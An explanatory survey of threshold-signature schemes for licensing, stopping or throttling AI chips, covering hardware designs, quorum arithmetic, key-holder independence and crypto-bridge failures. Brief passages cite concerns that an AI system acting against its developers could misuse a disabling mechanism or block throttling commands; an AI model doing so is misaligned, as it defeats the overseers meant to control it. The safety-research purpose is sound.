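# Multi-party and threshold authorization for commands that disable or throttle AI chips

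## Remote commands to AI chips and the case for shared control

AI chips are specialised processors, mostly found in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Some researchers have proposed building these chips so that an outside authority could remotely stop them, slow them down, or change the rules about which computations they will run. Under multi-party authorization, a version of this proposal, several states or institutions each hold a secret key, and a chip acts only on a message that enough of them have signed, so no single government or company can give the command. No one has built this version yet. A signed message with this power over a chip is a hardware governance command, and whoever controls one of the signing keys is a key holder.

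One reason for wanting remote commands is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips, but smugglers evade the restrictions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that chips should need a regularly renewed licence, so that any bought in breach of the controls would stop working. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) also considers emergencies, such as a leading laboratory finding that an ordinary way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to develop bioweapons.

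### How a chip checks who sent a command

If a chip acted on any incoming "off" message, anyone could shut it down, so it needs to check where each message came from. Digital signatures make this possible. A key holder's computer generates a secret number, called the private key, and uses it to calculate a second number, called the public key. Anyone may have a copy of the public key, because working out the private key from it would take an impractical amount of computing.

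To sign a command, the holder of the private key first runs it through a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint (256 bits in one common version). Changing one character of the message produces a completely different fingerprint. The holder then combines the fingerprint with the private key in a calculation that produces the signature. The chip computes the fingerprint of the command it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. Nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key.

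*Governable AI* (2025), a proposal for enforcing rules on AI systems, follows this procedure to sign a set of rules, using a small chip inside a USB key. The signed rules can then be sent over any channel, secure or not, because checking the signature on arrival would reveal any tampering. A signature does not establish when a command was made, so somebody could record a genuine licence and use it again. To prevent this, Petrie's design has the AI chip generate a fresh random number and makes each licence valid only for that number.

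All of this depends on the chip having the right public key, because an owner who could replace it could sign any command themselves. Manufacturers guard against this with a root of trust, a small part of the chip that the owner cannot alter and that every later check depends on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the root of trust in Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip. The manufacturer fuses keys into the silicon, and at start-up the chip verifies the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Verified firmware can then check commands from outside. The technique is well established, and CNAS notes that iPhones use similar on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorized apps.

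A chip meant to restrict its own owner needs a little more than a phone does. It needs rollback protection, which prevents the owner from reinstalling older firmware that is genuinely signed but lacks the restriction. It also needs secure memory that keeps its contents without power, so the chip can keep a record of the licences it has already used. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, concluded from public documentation that the H100 appears to have both.

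The private key never needs to be on the chip. An attacker who takes the chip apart and reads every circuit will find only public keys, which cannot be used to sign commands. This makes the private key the main target for theft, wherever it is stored.

### From one key to a quorum

In the CNAS proposal, a single body, either the manufacturer or a regulator, renews the licences, which are signed permissions that let a chip run for a limited time or number of operations. Whoever controls that body's key controls every chip that relies on it. Petrie points out that someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences and bypass the off-switch. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, worry that attackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' intentions, might instead use a disabling mechanism to take down computing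 infrastructure that people depend on.

Deciding who should hold the key is also a problem. A few countries dominate chip production, and Ansari expects many states to find centralized remote-disable authority unacceptable. The question is unsettled even within a single country. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill described in the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against dangerous AI systems. But Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that who pulls the trigger remains "dangerously unclear".

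A k-of-n quorum replaces a single key with n keys held by different parties, and a command is valid only if at least k of them sign it. Suppose states A, B and C hold one key each and the chip requires two signatures. A and B can slow a chip down over C's objection. C cannot issue a valid command alone, and neither can a thief who has stolen C's key. If a fire destroys C's key, A and B can still issue commands.

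A chip can check for multi-party approval with a few lines of code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives pseudocode for approving a firmware update. The processor hashes the update and goes through the attached signatures one at a time, skipping any signer who is not on its list or has already been counted. It tests the rest against the public keys it holds and accepts the update once k signatures have passed. Skipping repeat signers prevents one key holder from meeting the threshold alone by signing k times.

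Quorums can fail in two ways. Seizure means that one actor gains the power to issue commands alone, or to withhold them alone. Deadlock means that a justified command cannot go out because too few key holders sign. The smallest group that can cause a deadlock by refusing has n − k + 1 members and is called a blocking coalition. With three key holders the possibilities are these:

| Rule | Keys an actor needs to issue commands alone | Refusals needed to block a command |
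|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |

The number of keys needed to issue an abusive command and the number of refusals needed to cause a deadlock always add up to n + 1, where n is the number of key holders and a lost key counts as a refusal. Each extra signature required therefore raises the first number by one and lowers the second by one.

Withholding a signature counts as seizure because, in many of these designs, a chip stops when its licence runs out. If licences had to be signed under the 3-of-3 rule, any one of the three states could shut down everyone's chips by not signing. The arithmetic also assumes that the key holders are independent. If B signs whatever A asks, A effectively has two keys.

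### How the proposal developed

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed giving several parties digital "votes" and "vetoes" over the riskiest training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold these rights. The proposal was more about starting computations than stopping chips. The chips would begin processing a job only after all the parties had signed it using multisignature cryptography, in which several parties sign the same message.

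One cited precedent for shared control is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires more than one authorized person to open. The comparison is loose, since those people normally answer to one government and the key holders of an international scheme would not.

Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and they think it could have good or bad effects on the distribution of power. It would stop a lone actor from taking a step with enormous consequences for everyone else. But it would also let each veto holder block technical advances, including good ones, and they cite cases in which generous veto rights obstructed the aims they were supposed to serve. Voters would also need to know about a training run to decide sensibly, but the details may be commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest more research on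 whether zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it, could solve this problem.

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) shifted attention from individual training runs to the rules that chips enforce. It proposed attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, with firmware that a multilateral process would renew periodically, for example through multisignature contracts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a three-part study, describes a "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, monitors everything going in and out, and can block computations that break its ruleset. The paper leaves open who sets the ruleset, with options ranging from the chip's owner to "a quorum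 of states".

The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proposes that a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign any new ruleset. This would give each approver a veto and make it hard for one country to use the rules for political ends. Every ruleset would expire, after three months for instance, so that chip owners could not keep using an old one indefinitely. But a single approver could then lock down chips worldwide by refusing to sign any new ruleset before the current one expired. To prevent this, the design lets a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

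That repair also has weaknesses. If an extension needs very few signatures, an approver could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If there are only three approvers and an extension needs two signatures, two of them can refuse to sign an extension for the third unless it meets their demands.

According to the same report, powerful states are unlikely to accept ordinary k-of-n voting unless they have enough votes to block a change. Otherwise, the other states could, for example, pass a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one country. But states that did not know which of them would be outvoted might see some value in a supermajority that can restrain any one of them. The choice of k is mostly political, since the pseudocode works with any value.

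By mid-2025, lists of possible chip features routinely included shared control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names multiparty control among the hardware features that chip-producing states could require, and likens it to distributing a veto. *Governable AI* proposes M-of-N signatures as an optional addition to its rule-signing procedure and compares them to a parliamentary majority.

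In September 2025, Petrie's off-switch paper gave a more mundane reason for a quorum, which is to prevent a thief who breaks into one vault from gaining control of the chips. This argument applies even to a country that does not intend to share power, since three offices of the same government could hold the keys. The argument does not reassure a foreign buyer, and Petrie treats how authorization decisions are made as outside the paper's scope.

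### How far along it is

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Hardware off-switches fall under "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disabling is also rated "requires R&D" technically, but "speculative" politically because of objections about sovereignty. Multiparty control of training runs is rated "speculative" overall and has no prototype.

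The ratings come from published work, so they would not reflect an unannounced project inside a chip company, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Still, the hope in the flexHEG memo was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, and Ansari's survey also puts flexHEG in the "requires R&D" tier.

Ansari finds that others have proposed shared authority to disable chips as a concept, but that nobody has designed it in detail. This may slightly understate the flexHEG reports, which do contain a voting procedure and a way to bypass an obstructive signer. But the gaps Ansari lists for multiparty control of training runs are large: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the signing would add. *Resourced Authority* (2026), published four months later, calls the licence-signing key the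 locus of governance authority. One label in its diagram lists three very different possible holders: a threshold of representatives, a regulator or an escrow arrangement.

Ansari adopts the CNAS report's estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and that it would then take about four more years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature. On those figures, work begun in April 2026 would reach wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034. The development estimate dates from January 2024 and covers on-chip security, but it doesn't include time for states to agree on who holds the keys.

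A weaker version could arrive sooner. Petrie's 2024 paper suggested that existing chips might support licensing through new firmware within a year, and that firmware could in principle check several signatures as easily as one. The drawback is weak physical security. The H100's protections were built for cloud computing, where customers who share a machine must not see each other's data, and Ansari cites a RAND report that found they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

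## Deciding what the signatures do: stop a chip, keep it running, or change its rules

A designer has to decide what the key holders will sign before deciding how many of them must sign. They could sign a stop command, which makes a running chip stop or slow down; a renewable licence, which a chip needs to keep running; or a rule update, which changes the rules a chip enforces on all its work. These options differ most when no message arrives. A chip that obeys stop commands keeps running, a chip that needs licences stops when its licence expires, and a chip that accepts rule updates keeps running under its old rules. The same threshold can therefore protect against wrongful shutdown when it applies to stop commands, and against unauthorized use when it applies to licences.

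### Why a stop command is easy to ignore

A stop command has to reach the chip, and the chip's owner may not want it to. Petrie rejects stop commands because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet, as a smuggled chip could easily be. Petrie and colleagues extend this objection to any chip, hidden or not, because its owner ultimately controls what information reaches it and can filter out a stop command. Adding more signatures would not help, because a signature proves that a message is genuine but does not help deliver it.

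If the owner cooperates, there are simpler ways to stop a chip. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks doing this globally would be almost impossible.

Licences give the owner a reason to deliver the authorities' messages, because blocking them shuts down the owner's own chip. This design, in which a chip stops unless it keeps receiving valid licences, is called a dead man's switch. In the same article, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests a version in which every data-centre chip needs a new message each minute. The chip does not have to be online, since *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which presents licensing as a "pause button" for chips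 already in use, allows people to handle the requests instead of a network.

That proposal measures licences in computation. Each chip gets a budget of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic of AI work, and its owner must apply for another licence when the budget runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other things a chip could count, including running time, energy use and data moved to memory. In the 2024 paper on firmware licensing, Petrie preferred clock cycles, which are fairly easy to count securely and roughly track the amount of computation. The unit affects how much control the signers have, because an owner can save a budget of operations for later, while a licence with an end date lapses even if unused.

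### Inside Petrie's embedded off-switch

Ansari considers Petrie's 2025 off-switch the most detailed design of its kind. The licence check in Petrie's earlier firmware version might give a skilled attacker with physical access a single point to target. The newer design spreads the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right according to the first bit of its address. It does that job only while it has permission:

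1. When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance, a count of the operations it may still perform, starts at zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The nonce is 128 bits long and comes from a circuit that needs only about 70 transistors.
3. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
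4. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry. If the licence is valid, the block adds a specified amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

Nothing outside the block has to be trustworthy. Even a hostile owner can carry the messages, because the worst they can do is fail to deliver them. An old licence would work again only if its nonce were repeated. Petrie imagines a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, with each block receiving two licences a day for five years. That is about 3.7 trillion licences (Petrie's own total is ten times too high), and the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>.

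Restarting the chip does not help the owner either, since it resets the allowance to zero. But this means a power cut also wipes out any unused permission, and the chips cannot restart until the authorizer signs again. If the authorizer is a quorum of states, enough of them must be available to sign whenever a data centre reboots.

The design takes up little space on the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates. Petrie estimates that a whole block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The nonces total roughly 10 kilobytes, but sending out even that much data may worry operators who keep their data centres cut off from outside networks for security.

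Petrie's main security argument is that attackers lose their usual advantage of having to succeed only once, because they must defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the jobs those circuits do. The design mainly aims to stop a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal. Ansari points out that the blocks are vulnerable because they are physically exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Nobody can test how much this matters until there is a prototype.

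Petrie also recommends putting several types of block on each chip, so that one flaw does not unlock the whole chip. Some would use a secret key that the chip and the authorizer share. Others would use no cryptography. They would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to reveal the 50 that the block selected. If one party alone held the shared secrets for any type, it could stop the whole chip by withholding that type's licences, no matter how many states had signed the others. The key holders would therefore need to divide control of those secrets too.

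### When refusing to sign stops the chip

If the signatures approve licences instead of stop commands, key holders can stop a chip by refusing to sign. When stop commands need k of n signatures, any k key holders can stop a chip, and any n − k + 1 (a blocking coalition) can prevent a stop by withholding their signatures. When licences need k of n signatures, any k can keep the chip running, and a blocking coalition can stop it once its current allowance runs out.

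Suppose there are five key holders and four must sign. For stop commands this is a demanding rule, since four states have to agree before anyone loses computing power. For licences, two states can turn off every chip. The full set of possibilities for n = 5 is:

| Signatures required (k) | Licences: holders needed to stop chips | Licences: holders needed to keep chips running | Stop commands: holders needed to stop chips | Stop commands: holders needed to keep chips running |
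|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Only under a 3-of-5 rule does a shutdown need the same number of states whether the signatures authorize stop commands or renew licences. Requiring at least four states to agree before a shutdown takes a 4-of-5 rule for stop commands but a 2-of-5 rule for licences, because a licence that needs two signatures lapses only if four states refuse to sign.

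A 5-of-5 rule gives the strongest protection against abuse of stop commands, but when applied to licences it lets any one party disable every chip by withholding its signature. Some states might want that power. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing power. They do not expect blocs to use it regularly, but the threat would give states that are falling behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

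The threat of retaliation might discourage abuse of such a veto, since a state that refused to license its rivals' chips could expect the same treatment. But it wouldn't deter a state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips, because that state could refuse to sign for everyone else and keep computing. Aarne and Petrie raise this danger about updates that chips need to keep running, and it applies equally to licences.

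They suggest the opposite arrangement as a protection against abuse. A licence from any one of a set of major states would be enough, so disabling anyone's chips would effectively require all of those states to agree. With five states, this is the 1-of-5 row of the table. It protects well against a political shutdown, but any holder can license whomever it likes. It is therefore a poor fit for an emergency caused by a key holder, because a state running a dangerous project can sign its own licences even if the other four want to stop it. A smuggler who steals any one of the five keys can also sign licences.

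Someone has to decide to send a stop command, but a chip that needs a licence to keep running can stop without anyone deciding to withhold one. A cyberattack, a lost key or a government that has not made up its mind could each keep the licence from arriving. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed all the licensing keys would disable the chips permanently. Under a k-of-n rule, destroying n − k + 1 keys beyond recovery would be enough.

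To cope with network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup. A chip that needed a message every minute, as Nitzberg proposes, would stop sooner after a refusal but would also stop during any outage longer than a minute.

Licences can also help states check on one another. Suppose a state reports that some of its chips are missing, and its rivals suspect the chips are in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie point out that the state could help rebuild trust by proving that the missing chips have no licences. As Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, proving that nobody has issued a licence is harder than proving that one exists, since an existing licence is itself the evidence.

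The threshold determines how many key holders would have to prove that they have not signed. If a valid licence needs k of n signatures, proof from n − k + 1 holders is enough, because too few others remain to make one. Under a 5-of-5 rule, only one state would have to provide proof, while a 1-of-5 rule would require it from all five, including the state under suspicion.

### Changing the rules for every chip

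Authorities can withhold a licence from a single data centre, whereas a set of rules would normally apply to everyone. Petrie and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to use rules to exert arbitrary power over one user. Rules can also be more selective than licences about the work they prevent. For example, a rule could stop a chip from continuing to train a large model unless the model had passed a safety test, while still allowing scientific simulations.

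Such rules are hard to write. The chip would have to detect a dangerous computation from technical information alone, but the danger often depends on what someone does with the results. Aarne and Petrie also note that the rules would concern new technology that even its developers do not fully understand. Rule updates therefore seem better suited to limits that states have had time to negotiate than to a sudden emergency involving one data centre.

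If a blocking coalition refuses to sign an update, the old rules stay in place, which is much less drastic than blocking a licence. (Aarne and Petrie put the size of such a coalition at n − k, but under a 3-of-5 rule two refusals still leave three holders who can sign.) However, an owner can avoid an unwelcome update, like a stop command, by keeping it from reaching the chip. FlexHEG rulesets expire for this reason, so holders who can block a renewal have the same power as those who can withhold a licence.

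Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. These updates do not need an expiry date because owners have no reason to avoid them. The first set of rules might ban all computations above a moderate size, and later updates would add exceptions for work that had proved safe. The key holders could refuse to lift a restriction but could not impose a new one.

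The drawback is that the key holders could not force owners to fix security flaws in the original rules. They also could not lower the size limit if better algorithms made computations below it dangerous.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip without a valid licence could keep running in a limited form. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which it would fall to 1% of its normal performance, and compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that sells customers licences to unlock features of a processor. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip could restrict only one capability, such as memory transfers. According to Hall, the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in September 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to throttle or suspend their products as well as shut them down.

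*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) presents a hardware design that slows AI work by restricting a chip's memory. An AI chip constantly moves data between its processing cores and several layers of memory, so slowing these transfers leaves the cores waiting for data. Three of the controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the cores use, and one acts on the smaller "shared memory" inside each core.

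They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running language models. They tested the two stages of a model's work separately: prefill, when it processes the user's text, and decode, when it produces a reply piece by piece. The most severe settings cut each resource to an eighth, or made the delay eight times as long, with these results:

| Control | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
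|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Fewer responses from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |

No single control slows both stages severely, so throttling a chatbot throughout its work would take at least two. Each control needs little hardware, no more than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), and the shared-memory control needs no flip-flops. The setting changes in one clock cycle, and in the prefill tests performance settled at its new level within 80,000 cycles. At the A100's clock speed, that is about 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds that Ma and Forzani give.

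Throttling could also spare other users. Ma and Forzani ran six programs that did not involve language models, including scientific and graphics work, and the memory controls generally slowed them far less than they slowed AI tasks. The main exception was a simulation program that also relies heavily on shared memory. Disabling some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. In a multi-state scheme, a government may be more willing to accept a quorum that can slow its language models than one that can also halt its weather forecasts.

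The evidence comes from simulation and covers running finished models, not training new ones. The design also assumes that nobody can physically alter the chip, whereas Petrie's blocks are meant to withstand an owner who tries. Ma and Forzani are mainly concerned with an AI system that misuses the computer it runs on, so they put their controls beyond the reach of its software. But they acknowledge that the AI system or a hostile person may try to block a throttling instruction that comes from outside the chip. Every stop command has this weakness, which a designer could avoid by making slow operation the default and requiring a licence for full speed, as in the RAND proposal.

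The safety a slowdown provides also depends on how many chips the owner has. O'Gara and colleagues give 100,000 H100s as a typical scale for training leading models. Cutting the speed of that many chips by 80% would leave roughly the capacity of 20,000, while cutting it to 1% would leave the capacity of 1,000. Ma and Forzani argue that throttling either gives people more time to investigate or forces the AI system to use a weaker model. This helps more if the danger grows with speed than if a single slow answer, such as a workable weapon design, would do the damage.

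### What no quorum can take away

A baseline ruleset is a restricted set of computations that a chip always allows, even when its authorization has lapsed. It limits the harm a quorum can do by withholding permission, and Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It could allow any work on a small group of chips whose outside connection is too slow for them to join a larger group. It could also allow specific work that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place or running a common scientific simulation.

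A refusal to sign does much less damage when the baseline is generous. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips used for running finished models could operate without a licence, and that owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two states that refused to sign could then halt the development of advanced AI, but not the everyday services that rely on existing models. Aarne and Petrie think this would make states more willing to accept rules they cannot veto. But they expect major states would still refuse to let others keep them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

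A baseline is valuable because it is permanent, but this also makes it risky. Owners would have little reason to install an update that narrowed their guaranteed rights, and the authorities could not easily force them to, so mistakes might last as long as the chips. For example, someone might discover years later that a model on the approved list can help make weapons.

Adding models to the list therefore needs its own quorum. If one state could approve models by itself, it could exempt its own work from the international rules, and the others could not reliably undo the decision. A high threshold makes more sense here than for ordinary licences, because refusing to approve a new model takes nothing away from anyone.

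Not every chip could enforce a baseline. Petrie's security blocks count operations without identifying their purpose, so they cannot distinguish a hospital's diagnostic model from the training of a dangerous one. Petrie suggests that later versions might issue licences for particular models or types of work. The flexHEG design has a separate processor that monitors the chip's activity, but Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to include in early versions. RAND's 1% fallback would be a crude substitute, since it would let the owner run anything, but too slowly for most large projects.

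*Resourced Authority* proposes a limit in the other direction, a maximum built into the hardware that no licence can exceed. The maximum would have to be set in units the chip can measure, such as FLOP or running time. It could reduce the main risk of 1-of-n licences, which is that one state will license a dangerous project against the wishes of all the others. It would need to cover the total over a whole period, because otherwise that state could sign one licence after another.

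## Choosing who holds the keys

A chip can count the signatures on a command, but it cannot check whether the signers decided independently. If one ministry can give orders to three of the five key holders, a 3-of-5 rule lets that ministry act alone. A designer therefore has to ask what each candidate would add to the group and who could give it orders.

### The candidates

Most proposals start with major states or blocs, which, as Aarne and Petrie point out, have enough bargaining power to insist on a say. Adding more states makes abuse harder, but it also makes new restrictions harder to adopt if every holder must sign them. Even the least concerned member must then accept that the risk is real, and a larger group is more likely to include a member with very little concern. A larger group will also take longer to agree, while the technology keeps advancing.

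Smaller states have little reason to cooperate with a scheme that only powerful states control. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of them act as one key holder. The bloc would need its own voting rule. If thirty states share a key and all must agree to use it, a single objector can block its use, which in a licence scheme counts towards a shutdown. A simple majority rule would avoid most of these stalemates but would let sixteen governments commit the other fourteen. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the European Union and Canada already want to band together to bargain over American AI.

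Keys could also go to institutions within a state. A regulator has the staff and legal powers to find out what a data centre is doing, but it usually answers to the government in some way. A judge can check whether an order is lawful and hear the chip owner's side. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking exported chips, would prohibit features that disable a chip without due process. Giving a court one of the keys would be one way to build due process into the command itself. But judges are poorly placed to decide whether a training run is dangerous, and a judge who reads the evidence properly will rarely be the fastest to sign.

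Independent auditors can assess the technical danger, but they often depend on fees from the companies they inspect. Sastry and colleagues say that whoever controls a training run should have an incentive to judge its risk accurately. An auditor who loses clients by refusing to sign has the wrong incentive. A regulator could solve this by paying auditors from an industry-wide levy, but they would then depend on the regulator.

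Chipmakers know the hardware best. In one arrangement that Sastry and colleagues describe, a regulator renews the licences and the chip's manufacturer administers them. They also warn that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have a profit motive to grant too much access. A chipmaker whose sales depend on customers using its chips has much the same motive. Companies might get a key anyway, since Aarne and Petrie think some multinationals have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. By contrast, Ansari worries that established AI developers could capture the controls and use them against competitors. For example, a developer with a key could refuse to license its rivals' chips.

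The last candidate is an international body. Aarne and Petrie imagine one that would set the standard for secure chips, oversee their production and keep a register of chips, factories and data centres. This work would make it a well-informed signer, perhaps better informed than any single state. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. But as Ansari points out, the IAEA works with its members' consent and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. States that accept inspectors might be less willing to admit them if the inspecting body could also help shut down the facilities it inspects.

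### A test of independence

For each pair of key holders, the designer can check whether one government's order, one employer, one supplier or access to one building would be enough to control both keys. If so, it is safer to count the pair as a single key.

One government's order can cut off users worldwide. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models (Fortune, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic staff. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) explains that the company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users in allied countries lost access without warning until Washington lifted the controls on 1 July.

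An American chipmaker or auditing firm that held a key could receive the same kind of order. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to withhold something, which is probably easier to demand than an action such as signing a stop command. In a licence scheme, a government could stop chips just by ordering keyholders to withhold approval.

Suppose a scheme has seven key holders and licences need four signatures, so that four refusals stop the chips:

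| Key holder | Government that could prevent it from signing |
|---|---|
| US regulator | United States |
| American chipmaker | United States |
| American auditing firm | United States |
| International body that keeps its key in an American company's data centre | United States |
| Chinese ministry | China |
| European Union | None acting alone |
| Group of smaller states | Depends on the group's voting rule |

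No holder has more than one key, but the United States could still stop every chip. It could order its own regulator and two American firms to withhold their approval, and order the company that runs the data centre to cut off access to the international body's key, which is kept there. It might not be able to issue a licence alone, because cutting off access to that key is easier than using it. If the key were moved to another country, the United States could force only three refusals, and a shutdown takes four.

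Aarne and Petrie consider dividing a state's votes among several representatives who could each vote differently, but they expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc. If they do, giving five keys to five officials of the same state would provide some protection against theft but almost none against their own government. A shared employer can have the same effect.

Key holders may share a supplier without noticing. Even two hostile governments may buy the devices that hold their keys from the same manufacturer, or generate the keys with the same software. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method for generating random numbers. Private keys are secret random numbers, so if every holder generated its key with a method that one agency could predict,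 that agency could work out all the keys without any holder's cooperation.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each provide a chip component that does the same job, and that the chip lock down if the results differ. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the chip as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. The same approach suits the signing equipment. Duplication raises security overhead, from 5% to 10% in Aarne and Petrie's example.

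The simplest question is whether the holders store their keys in the same building. Two holders who rent space in the same secure vault could lose both keys to one fire, burglary or police raid.

### Nine keys and one company

Cryptocurrency companies have long used shared keys to guard large sums of money, and some have discovered too late that their signers were not independent. The Ronin bridge, for example, moved funds between Ethereum and a smaller blockchain that Sky Mavis had built for its game Axie Infinity. Nine computers called validators each held a key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures.

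Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the same game. In November 2021, when heavy traffic was overwhelming the network, the Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis temporary permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems took control of its four validators and used the old permission to obtain the fifth signature. They withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of a digital dollar called USDC, worth about $600 million in total. Sky Mavis said it learned of the theft six days later, when a user could not make a withdrawal. The FBI attributed the attack to North Korean hackers.

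The bridge would have scored poorly on the independence test from the start, because one employer held four keys and needed only one more. The fifth key was nominally separate, but it stopped being so because of a temporary favour during a busy month. A single assessment at launch is therefore not enough. For example, if a small state's signing office asked a larger ally to cover for it during a staff shortage, their keys would no longer be independent, but the list of key holders would not change.

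Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold from five signatures to eight. This made theft harder, but it also let any two validators block a withdrawal, and Sky Mavis had four. If the signatures had instead approved licences that chips needed to run, the same change would have let one company disable the chips by refusing to sign.

Multichain, another bridge operator, failed more completely. It divided its private keys into shares and kept them on separate servers, which had to cooperate to produce a signature. In July 2023, more than $100 million left its bridges without explanation. A week later the company announced that Chinese police had taken away its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May and confiscated Zhaojun's computers, phones and hardware wallets. It said the servers holding the key shares ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and the rest of the team had lost access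 to them.

This explanation comes from the company, and it does not settle who moved the money. If it is right, the cryptography could have worked perfectly and still protected nobody, because one person's login opened all the servers. In that case, a single arrest also created both of the dangers a quorum is supposed to prevent, since whoever had the login could act alone and the remaining staff could not act at all. A diagram of the servers would have shown several share holders, so an auditor would have had to ask whose name was on the cloud account to find the problem.

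### Rules for outside members

Blockchain projects now have a rough standard for choosing key holders. Many have a "security council", a group of key holders who can change the project's code in an emergency. L2BEAT, an organisation that assesses the safety of projects built on top of Ethereum, requires a council to have at least eight members before the project can earn the middle of its three ratings. At least 75% of the members must sign to approve a decision, and enough of them must come from outside the organisation running the project that they can block one.

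In a council of eight where six must sign, any three members can block a command. At least three members must therefore be outsiders, so that insiders cannot reach six signatures on their own.

The L2BEAT rule would work well for stop commands but much less well for licences, because five insiders could still refuse to sign, and three refusals are enough to shut everything down. A licence scheme also needs a rule that no government or company controls enough keys to block a licence. With eight keys and a threshold of six, that means no more than two keys each.

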